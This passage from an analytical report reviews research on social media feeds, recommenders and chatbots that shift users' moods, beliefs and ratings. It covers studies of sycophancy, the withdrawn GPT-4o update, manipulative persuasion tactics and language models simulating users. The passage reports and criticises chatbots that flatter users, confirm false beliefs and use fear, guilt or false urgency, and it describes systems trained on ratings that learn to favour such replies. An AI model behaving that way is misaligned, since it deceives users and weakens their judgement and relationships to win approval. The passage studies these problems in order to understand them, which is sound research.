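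The researchers measured the words people used in their own posts. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and that people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. With groups this large, researchers can detect an effect about half that size.

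Word choice is weak evidence about mood, so it gives only limited support to Kramer and colleagues' conclusion that emotional states spread between people without their awareness. Someone whose friends are posting about redundancies may hold back their holiday photos out of tact and feel no worse. Nobody in the experiment said how they felt, so it provides little evidence about the effect of content on mood and none about the effect of mood on a report.

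In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) found a similar spread without anyone editing a feed, in a natural experiment using data from millions of Facebook users. Rain in one city changed the emotional content of posts there, and also of posts by friends in cities where it wasn't raining. The rain had no direct way to affect those friends, so the change presumably came through the friendship.

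These results also suggest that posts are a poor substitute for satisfaction reports. The weather made little difference to life satisfaction in Lucas and Lawless's data, but rain changed what people wrote on Facebook. A developer who estimated users' satisfaction from the tone of their messages would be measuring something that responds to the weather more than life satisfaction does.

The 2014 experiment also caused an outcry, partly because the participants had agreed only to Facebook's ordinary terms of service. A developer who wants to measure how an assistant's jokes affect mood has the same problem with consent. The problem is worse for persuasion, because the obvious trial would tell some users false things about their week. People can agree to this in advance, but then they will expect it, which may change how they respond.

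### From using a platform to reported wellbeing

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated reported wellbeing about 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who kept using Facebook. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

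Allcott and a larger team later ran two bigger experiments before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks reported an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. The same comparison for Instagram showed an improvement of 0.041. On a Sunday scale where answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, these effects would be roughly a tenth of a point.

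These are actual reports from randomly assigned people, which the emotional-contagion experiment lacks. But deactivation changes several things at once. Someone who leaves Facebook sees different content, has more spare time, and perhaps stops comparing their life with other people's. They also know that they have left, and if they expect a break to do them good, that belief alone could raise the wellbeing they report. The 2020 study measured changes in both political beliefs and wellbeing, but its results don't show whether one led to the other. Leaving Facebook might have made people calmer about politics and therefore happier, or it might have had each effect separately.

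### From ranking to stated preferences

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first, which is a narrower change than removing the feed. Engagement ranking promoted angry posts that attacked the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

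The researchers also worked out what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by what users said they wanted. The feed had less anger and hostility but may have contained more posts that agreed with the user's own views. Replacing clicks with stated satisfaction could have the same effect, because people may sincerely rate agreement highly, and a system trained on their ratings would then supply it.

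In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues reordered the real feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, to show more or fewer hostile political posts for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. This shifted users' feelings toward the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that ranking alone can change an attitude within days. A developer would still need to know how much such a change affects what users say about their own lives.

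### Understanding people or exploiting them

Platforms mostly have logs of what they showed and what people clicked. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) ask whether a ranker that earns more clicks understands people better or exploits their weaknesses. They first show each item to a user alone, and count the items most likely to be clicked as the user's initial favourites. They then let a ranker arrange whole lists, and record how many items the user clicks and what share of those clicks goes to favourites. They call it manipulation if clicks rise and the favourites' share falls.

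They illustrate this with ways to travel, each scored on time and price, with lower scores being better. The favourite scores 0.1 for time and 0.8 for price, and a rival scores 0.8 and 0.2. A third option, the decoy, resembles the rival but is worse on both, at 1.0 and 0.4, and so makes the rival look good. When the favourite is at the top of the list, users click on 25.6% of the options, and half of the clicks go to the favourite. When the rival and decoy are above it, users click on 26.4% of the options, but only 24% of the clicks go to the favourite.

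Much of that drop comes from position, because the simulated users don't always look at the end of the list. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the decoy with a middling option, moving the favourite from top to bottom cut its share from 45% to 21% but left total clicks unchanged. So the bad ordering increases total clicks because of the decoy.

For a more realistic test, they used a model of clicking behaviour that other researchers had fitted to real web search logs. They trained several rankers on data that came half from lists ordered by initial preference and half from lists arranged to get the most clicks.

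| How the ranker orders a list | Items clicked | Share of clicks on favourites | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1 |
| Learned, scoring each item separately | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| Learned, considering the whole list | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| By trying every order and keeping the most clicked | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

The manipulation score compares a list with the ordering by initial preference. It is 1 if the list gets no more clicks and sends no smaller a share of them to favourites, and it rises with more clicks or a smaller share to favourites. The gap between the two learned rankers is small. The training data had a larger effect. As more of the data came from click-maximising lists, every learned ranker got more clicks and sent a smaller share of them to favourites.

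A test on logs from an online game company gave similar results. When all the training data came from a click-maximising policy, a ranker that used a user's recent clicks had a click rate of 48.6%, compared with 46.4% for a version that ignored them. The share of clicks on favourites was 63.7%, down from 69.7%. When most of the data came from lists ordered by initial preference, the version that ignored recent clicks was more manipulative. A new system trained on an old one's logs could therefore learn to manipulate users even if nobody intended either system to do so.

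Zhu and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that real users can be heavily manipulated, because the users in their tests were models fitted to logs, and nobody asked a real person what they preferred. The model that supplied the clicks also supplied the "initial preferences". In this respect the study is weaker than that of Carroll and colleagues, who could compare their learned user model with the simulated users it was meant to describe. The abstract of the journal version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), is a little more careful than the preprint's, saying that a high click rate "does not necessarily mean" a better understanding of users, where the earlier abstract left out "necessarily".

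Falling clicks on favourites can also be a good sign. Someone who had never thought of singing would not have clicked on a choir shown alone, but might be delighted to find one in a list. The test would count that as a step toward manipulation because it measures departure from what people wanted beforehand, and a useful recommender will cause some departure.

Another approach looks at how a platform changes over the years. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses Amazon book ratings to test whether the recommender has made it harder for people to change their tastes, which would make them more predictable and so more profitable. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, rose over time among the users it covered, but it leaves out people who rarely rate books, and the paper doesn't claim conclusive evidence. Public ratings are also only a biased fraction of the data Amazon's system learns from, and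 ratings alone can't rule out that people's reading habits became more fixed for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

### Auditing with a causal graph

An auditor who can intervene on a recommender, for instance by feeding it different ratings, can do better than one who only reads its logs. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a causal graph for such audits, which includes a user's true initial preferences, their history with the system, other users' data, the recommendations and the ratings. The auditor chooses a variable to change, an outcome to observe and a way to quantify that outcome. They can test the system's influence on the user by changing the recommendations and observing the ratings, or the user's influence on the system by doing the reverse.

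Sharma and colleagues focus on the user's influence because they think auditors have neglected it. One of their measures is how much a user could raise the chance of seeing a given item by rating things differently. It has a forward-looking version and a backward-looking one. If a user sees only cat videos, the backward-looking version tests whether different past ratings would have led to more variety. If so, Sharma and colleagues attribute the narrow feed to the user's own choices. Another measure is how much another user's ratings can change what the user sees.

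They tested the measures on a public dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. A simple recommender gave users more control over their own recommendations than a neural network that processes ratings in sequence, but it also let strangers interfere more. The results were calculated from stored ratings, and nobody received a recommendation.

For an assistant, an audit like this could check whether a user who asks it to stop telling jokes before the Sunday question gets fewer jokes, but it couldn't show how the jokes affect the user's answer. The graph treats a rating as a function of the user's initial preferences, their history and perhaps other people's ratings. It has no variable for the user's beliefs or feelings, so it can't distinguish a rating that rose because the films improved from one that rose because the user was in a good mood.

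### Nobody has measured a whole path

None of these systems or experiments estimated a full path from content, through a belief or a mood, to what the user reported. Kuaishou and TikTok relate content to users' answers without estimating the belief or mood in between. The Facebook experiment measured effects only on users' words, which may or may not reflect their mood. The deactivation experiments asked people how they felt but changed too many things at once to show why they felt that way.

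Companies may have estimated such a path privately. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that nearly all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary and have little incentive to publicise evidence of manipulation. It cites separate studies showing that changes to recommendation algorithms can affect moods, beliefs and preferences. Showing that a change did harm is harder still, because people disagree about which changes are harmful.

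A platform could run the missing experiment by randomising what some viewers see, asking about their mood, and later asking about their satisfaction. The effects would probably be tiny. Suppose the content changes mood by 0.02 standard deviations, as much as word use changed on Facebook, and a change of one standard deviation in mood changes the satisfaction answer by 0.3 standard deviations. The effect on the answer through mood is then 0.006 standard deviations. To detect a difference that small reliably, the platform would need about 436,000 answers in each group. At fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, that is more than four billion views per group. A large video platform could probably collect that many, but most developers of personal assistants could not. Even then, separating the effect through mood from the effect through belief would require untestable assumptions about each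 viewer, as any path-specific estimate does.

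## Evidence from people talking with chatbots

Most research on people talking with chatbots concerns sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A chatbot that agrees with its user can shift beliefs and ratings enough that an experiment needs only a few hundred participants. The effect is at least ten times as large as that of removing posts from people's Facebook feeds, which changed the words they used by about 0.02 standard deviations. Participants usually rate the chatbot minutes after the conversation, so their report resembles a thumbs-up more than an answer to the Sunday question.

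### Flattery about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments. In the first, 804 people each read one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where strangers judge whether the poster is in the wrong, and imagined that they were the poster. In all four disputes, the top comment had gone against the poster, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants then read either GPT-4o's reply or a reply in a similar style that followed the human verdict.

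In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower the average was with the first, flattering version than with the other.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
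|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants rated the chatbot before they could act on its advice, and the conflicts they described had already happened. Unless the conversation itself counts as an experience, the higher ratings therefore can't have come through the help path, which leaves beliefs and mood. The researchers measured one relevant belief, whether participants thought they had been in the right, and flattery strengthened it. They didn't measure mood, so the experiments don't show how much of the rise in ratings came from persuasion and how much from better mood.

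Replies that got higher ratings left participants less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants reported only their intentions, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. But a developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward replies that make people less inclined to fix their quarrels.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery, because the other chatbot called its user's conduct morally unacceptable. The 9% therefore reflects both a liking for agreement and a dislike of criticism. The flattering version was realistic, though. Cheng and colleagues found that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do. Across 11 models, chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes where people had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

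Participants described the flattering and critical chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. Some users do notice flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions in which people described catching ChatGPT flattering them by pitching it deliberately bad business ideas or comparing its answers with other chatbots'. Many found the praise irritating, while others, including some dealing with trauma or isolation, sought it out. People who post about flattery on Reddit are more likely than most to have spotted it, so these accounts don't show how often ordinary users do.

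### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a more neutral comparison. They had GPT-4o answer without being told to take sides, then remove any language that validated the user. Their five preregistered studies involved 3,075 people, most of whom discussed personal situations with a chatbot.

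In one study, 391 people talked to either the flattering or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they received. The flattering chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on esteem, meaning validation and recognition of the user's strengths. The two scored about the same on practical information. In another study, 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

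Feeling understood doesn't fit neatly into the five-variable graph. It is partly a belief about the chatbot and partly a pleasant feeling, and some people would call it a good experience in its own right. Whether a developer should reward it is the same question as whether to reward an assistant for keeping a lonely user company.

The longest study randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have twelve conversations over three weeks. The researchers picked topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. After their sessions, people with the flattering chatbot reported feeling better and more understood than people with the neutral one, and found the conversations more helpful. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot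 remembered nothing between sessions. Perhaps they got better at explaining themselves or grew used to its manner. The sense of being understood also grew in the neutral group, but more slowly.

The flattering group was less satisfied with real-world social contact than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered this measure as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a result for one of their four main outcomes. Only one of those four changed clearly. People became almost as inclined to ask the flattering chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The researchers found no significant change in how well participants felt other people understood them, in their intellectual humility, or in how they rated themselves against the average person.

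The time people spent with others didn't change either, so the drop in satisfaction probably came from how they judged their social life. The chatbot may have raised their standard for a good conversation. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. This resembles the imagined person whose 8 out of 10 became 8 out of 50, though the change here was small and measured in real people. Or the chatbot may have turned users against the people they were discussing. The researchers tested this with 1,099 more participants and found no increase in blame after a single conversation, though three weeks might have a different effect.

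A developer who trained on ratings of each session would favour flattery, while one who asked about satisfaction with social contact would penalise it slightly. Asking later and about more of life, as the Sunday question does, might still miss the harm, because the flattering chatbot affected people's general emotional wellbeing no differently from the other two. Even for satisfaction with social contact, a trial needs about 400 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations reliably, so one user's weekly answers would hardly show a difference that small.

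### Errors that users miss and questions they dislike

Worse answers also don't always get lower ratings. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), Łajewska, Balog and colleagues chose ten questions whose answers were hard to find in the documents available to a search assistant. They wrote correct and incorrect answers, with and without a source. One incorrect answer recommended Penedès in Spain to a hiker who liked Malbec, though nobody makes Malbec there, and linked to a website about wine tours in the region. Ninety-six paid workers rated ten answers each and could open the links.

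The errors made no significant difference to the workers' satisfaction or to their confidence in the answers, and neither did a missing or useless source. It is less clear whether the workers noticed the errors. In the text, the researchers report no significant effect on how correct the workers judged the answers to be, but the accompanying results give a p-value of 0.014, below the researchers' threshold of 0.05. Workers in a smaller second study did notice when an answer covered only one side of an issue, and it affected their satisfaction. A reader can see that an answer is one-sided without knowing the facts, at least if it shows no sign of another view.

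The quality of the answer had little effect on the workers' beliefs about it, and therefore on their ratings. The chatbot that falsely confirmed a ticket booking exploited the same weak link between quality and belief. However, these workers had no plans to go hiking. A real traveller who reached Penedès would discover the mistake and would probably give a lower rating after the trip.

Ratings may also punish an assistant for work that users find tiresome. Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance over Style*, built five coaching chatbots for problems such as poor sleep. Thirty-one people talked to all five, which produced 155 conversations. Two of the chatbots mostly asked questions before recommending anything, and users ranked these lowest overall. Users cut off 58% of conversations with one and 71% with the other, compared with 16% to 19% for two chatbots that offered advice sooner.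 (The text and the detailed rankings disagree about which of the questioning chatbots came last.)

The most popular chatbot also asked about goals, reasons and obstacles, following advice from professional coaches, but it moved on to a recommendation at a sensible point. These results therefore don't show that people dislike a coach who asks about their motives. One user complained that a questioning chatbot had drifted off the topic, which sounds like a fair criticism. The researchers didn't track whether anyone slept better, so low ratings could reflect either useful discomfort or bad coaching.

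Previous use of chatbots also seemed to affect the rankings. Among people with moderate or extensive experience, 29% gave their top ranking to a chatbot that offered advice straight away, while nobody with little experience did. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that people prefer what they are used to. The finding is weak because the study had only 31 participants, but if it holds, an assistant's behaviour now could affect how users rate it later.

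### Thumbs-up ratings in real conversations

Anthropic can study ratings from people who brought their own problems to its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential. In such a conversation, the user might come to believe something false, hand their moral judgements over to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions for them. For example, the chatbot might agree with a user that their colleagues are conspiring against them, or write a break-up message for the user to send unchanged.

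The researchers sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, and a larger one graded the rest for each kind of potential, from none to severe. For all three kinds, conversations graded moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall, and the pattern was similar across subjects.

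Among conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred, those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief still got more thumbs-up than average. Those in which users had judged or acted against their own values got far fewer. This fits the persuasion path, since people who still believe something false have no reason to complain about it. But the researchers often identified the second group by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who write that to a chatbot are already complaining, so we would expect them to give low ratings.

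The analysis has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Only some users give ratings, and they may differ from those who don't. The model's grades are also approximate. They were within one level of the human graders' more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale one level can separate mild from moderate.

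Users' own wishes are probably the biggest complication. In most of the conversations that risked false beliefs, users were actively looking for confirmation. Someone who wants to hear that their colleagues are conspiring is more likely both to have such a conversation and to enjoy being agreed with. The higher share of thumbs-up is therefore an association and doesn't measure what would happen to ratings if Claude agreed less.

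Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer and supplies a reward for training. Theirs had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering replies stayed about the same, whereas raw thumbs ratings might have increased it. The model that judged which replies were disempowering was inconsistent, which may have distorted the result.

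### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 a change in training made GPT-4o, a widely used chatbot, noticeably more flattering. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the chatbot had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as well as complimenting users.

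OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the combined changes in the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

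Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and chose to release the update because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on a reward based on user reports, because users' approval was part of both the reward and the evidence that the reward had worked.

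OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI combined several changes in one update and published no version trained without the ratings. GPT-4o also flattered people before the update. The flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment came from a version released in November 2024.

### Counting manipulative moves and measuring their effects

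*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether manipulative language predicts what happens to people. If it does, a developer might be able to penalise such language wherever it appears instead of modelling the user. The nine studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who used the company's Gemini 3 Pro model to discuss public policy, investment and health supplements.

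Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to the chatbot for at least five turns, and gave their opinion again. In one condition, the researchers told the chatbot to push a particular view using manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same goal but didn't mention those tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that argued for one side. To measure behaviour, the researchers offered participants choices such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a cause. The researchers had invented the organisations, and told participants this afterwards.

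The researchers measured the process separately from the outcome. To measure the process, they used a language model to look for eight tactics in the chatbot's replies about public policy, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The model found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. To measure the outcome, they compared changes in belief and behaviour among people who used the chatbot with those in the group that read cards.

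The chatbot that manipulated more often wasn't reliably more persuasive. On public policy, both versions were better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. On investment, the instructions to manipulate made the chatbot better at strengthening beliefs people already held. On health, they made it better at reversing people's preferences, while the chatbot without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening them.

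Conversations in which the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which it maligned others or cast doubt on the user's surroundings were more likely to. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested. The chatbot may also have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting, which would make the tactic look ineffective even if it worked.

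Penalizing these tactics would therefore discourage treatment that many people would object to regardless of its effect, but it could leave much of the influence on beliefs in place. Measuring only the change in belief, however, would not distinguish a good argument from a scare story.

Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. If users' reports vary by country too, a developer can't assume that weights estimated in one country hold in another.

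### Why these are total effects

These studies support some arrows in the user model much better than others.

| Link | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's replies → beliefs | Cheng and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues | Established by random assignment; size depends on the comparison |
| Chatbot's replies → rating of the chatbot | Cheng and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues | Established, but only as a total over all paths |
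| Chatbot's replies → satisfaction with other people | Ibrahim and colleagues | One trial, on an exploratory measure |
| Feeling understood → preference for the chatbot | Ibrahim and colleagues | Suggested by people's stated reasons and by statistical analysis |
| False belief → thumbs-up | Sharma and colleagues | Suggested by an association in ratings |

Random assignment shows that the chatbot caused the differences between groups, but not by which path. A flattering reply may tell users they were right and put them in a good mood. It may also leave out the other person's point of view, as Cheng and colleagues found their flattering replies often did. The difference in ratings combines all these effects.

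Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that 59% of the shift toward asking the chatbot for advice ran through feeling understood, 48% through finding the conversations helpful, and 34% through positive feelings. These add up to 141%, so they can't be separate shares. Someone who feels understood probably also finds the conversation helpful and leaves it in a better mood, and each estimate includes some of the same influence.

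The researchers also did not randomise any of these feelings, so unmeasured causes could distort the estimates. A participant who was having a good month might have felt understood by whichever chatbot they talked to and been happy to ask it for advice again. The same problem affects the researchers' estimate that 41% of the fall in satisfaction with social contact came from users feeling almost as well understood by the chatbot as by people. They measured this feeling partly by asking users how well other people understand them, and someone who is already dissatisfied with their friends is likely to give a low answer.

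Effects may also not be additive, as with the plumber and the talk. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the chatbot sounded like a close friend or a machine. Flattery increased people's willingness to return, but by less when the chatbot sounded like a friend.

A trial could come closer to isolating a single path by randomising something on it. Cheng and colleagues told participants at the end whether their chatbot had instructions to agree or disagree with them. A researcher could instead tell a random half just before they rated it, much as the 1983 interviewer mentioned the weather to some people before asking about their lives. If the flattering chatbot's advantage disappeared among those who knew, its higher ratings probably depended on users mistaking its agreement for an honest opinion. If the advantage remained, enjoyment would be a more likely explanation.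 The result still wouldn't be a pure path effect, because some people would be annoyed that the chatbot had been told to agree with them, and annoyance also lowers ratings.

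## Who builds the user model and who decides which paths are approved

Building a user model is factual work, finding out which causal links exist inside a person and how strong they are, while approving paths requires a moral judgment about which kinds of influence deserve credit. Suppose a trial shows that flattery loses most of its advantage once users know that their chatbot had instructions to agree with them. The developer has then learned something about the persuasion path, but still has to decide whether to reward the enjoyment that remains.

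### Six possible builders

The table compares the people and programs that could do the factual job.

| Builder | What they can observe | What they tend to get wrong | Who gains, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers drawing the graph by hand | Everything the assistant does | They leave out arrows nobody thought of | Their employer gets higher ratings if the assistant can exploit a missing arrow |
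| A model learned from logs | What users saw, chose and rated | It predicts well from the wrong causes | The company that owns the logs, in the same way |
| Language models playing users | Text about people, plus whatever the developer supplies | They are too agreeable and too much alike | The developer saves the cost of asking people |
| Social scientists | Effects on volunteers in randomised trials | They measure averages, for influences nobody has optimised | The scientists get publications, more easily for striking effects |
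| Users describing themselves | Their own moods and beliefs | They miss influence they didn't notice | The users get a better assistant, though some also enjoy flattery |
| Outside auditors | Whatever access the developer allows or the law requires | They miss paths they have no data on | The auditors earn fees, which may come from the company they audit |

Survey experiments show that the five-variable graph for the Sunday question lacks a variable for what is on the user's mind, an omission even a careful engineer might make. Learning the model from logs doesn't solve this. In the 2022 recommender simulation, the learned user model's estimates were good for engagement but poor for what users' tastes would have been with a different recommender.

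Social scientists routinely randomise and check each other's results, as they did with the 1983 mood experiments. But they can take years to measure one causal link, and an assistant's style can change in one training run. Users can report their own moods, but they are bad at recognising when they are being persuaded. In the flattery experiments, participants called the flattering chatbot objective about as often as the critical one.

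### Language models as stand-ins for users

A language model can simulate a million users overnight, and no one is harmed if the assistant lies to them. Researchers have recently tested how closely simulated users resemble people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated customers on a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. The people and the language models simulating customers played the same role in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered more information and complained less. One of them, GPT-4o, was polite in 49% of its turns, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs.

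The simulated customers' ratings were also too high. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%, though it slightly underestimated whether the agent had completed the task. If every rating were too high by the same amount, the error would cancel out of a reward that counts gains over a baseline. But this error favours manner over results, so it wouldn't cancel and would probably tilt the reward toward flattery. The human participants were also role-playing, though, and didn't actually need the flight.

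On Zhou and colleagues' 100-point index of how closely simulators resemble people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, it became more human in some ways, but its score on a subset of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

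A path-specific reward depends on how much the user's report would change if the assistant acted differently, so a user model has to estimate that effect as well as give realistic answers. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026), three small commercial language models simulated 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 messages about climate change. On a 100-point scale, their answers differed from the real ones by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, about as much as those of two regressions fitted to human data (23.0 and 23.7). But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error.

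Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made this worse. Li and Ji judged realism using only people who had seen no message, as a developer without a trial would have to. The chosen prompt increased the error in estimated effects in eight of nine cases. In one case, which measured behaviour rather than belief, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The models also overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs, with a correlation of 0.39 in the simulated data and 0.11 in the human data. If a user model made the same mistake, it would overestimate how often good advice leads to action.

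In the test closest to the Sunday question, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four language models survey details about people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction (*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*). The average error was 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression, and was largest for the least satisfied people. The models gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt, and too much to unemployment, poor health and, in three of the four, education. The survey weights are associations and may not be causal effects. But a developer who treated the models' weights as causal would give an assistant too much credit for finding the user a course and too little for giving them control over their own time.

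The researchers suspected that the models were relying on similarities between words. To test this, they gave the models invented findings that linked life satisfaction to imaginary things, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, and then asked about phrases whose meaning fell in between. In three of the four models, predicted satisfaction changed smoothly as the wording moved from one phrase to the other. This is worrying in a user model for an assistant that chooses its own words.

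### Predicting a particular user

More detail about a person helps a language model predict their answers less than one might expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's answers. Twins built from just the person's demographics reached 0.145. The full twins' errors were no smaller than those of the demographic twins.

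Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why such twins can still look accurate. Predicting the average answer to every question scores well on many measures, and in four datasets it scored better than the language models. The researchers therefore measured how each person's answers differed from the average. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Roughly 61% of the variation in these differences was stable, and most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. The language model recovered about a tenth of that part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Fine-tuning on human answers made the two models examined worse at recovering it.

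So a developer who wants to know how a particular user feels about jokes should ask that user. The evidence shows that people's answers are fairly stable, but not that people know what causes them.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, 2026) found that digital twins can reproduce the average effect of an experiment but reveal little about who differs from it. This is risky if flattery works on only 2% of users, as in the simulation where a chatbot learned through training to target them. Jia (*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, 2026) found that simulated respondents are worst at subjective, varied or rare answers. Satisfaction reports are subjective, and the users most open to manipulation may be rare.

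Language models also lack some of the human habits a user model should describe. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which models did not show human response biases, such as agreeing with whatever a question proposes, but did react to wording changes that don't affect people. A simulated user can therefore give a plausible satisfaction rating without arriving at it as a person would.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulated ratings with real ones for 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. At every model size, models trained to simulate users tracked people's ratings better than models that were only prompted. But predicting a rating still doesn't show whether the user gave it because the assistant was helpful or because it was charming. For now, simulated users seem most useful for finding tricks that might work,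 which researchers can then test on people who have agreed to take part.

### Ratings can rise when an arrow is missing

The developer has a conflict of interest. In the earlier invented example with help and flattery, the correct graph produces a helpful assistant and raises satisfaction reports by 0.6, while the graph without the arrow from action to beliefs produces a flatterer and raises them by 1.7. If the developer compares the two versions by these reports, it will keep the faulty user model.

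This can happen without anyone intending it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes software that tests several designs of a web page and automatically publishes the most effective one, which may contain tricks that the site's owner never asked for. A company that tries ten user models and keeps the one with the happiest users is selecting in the same way.

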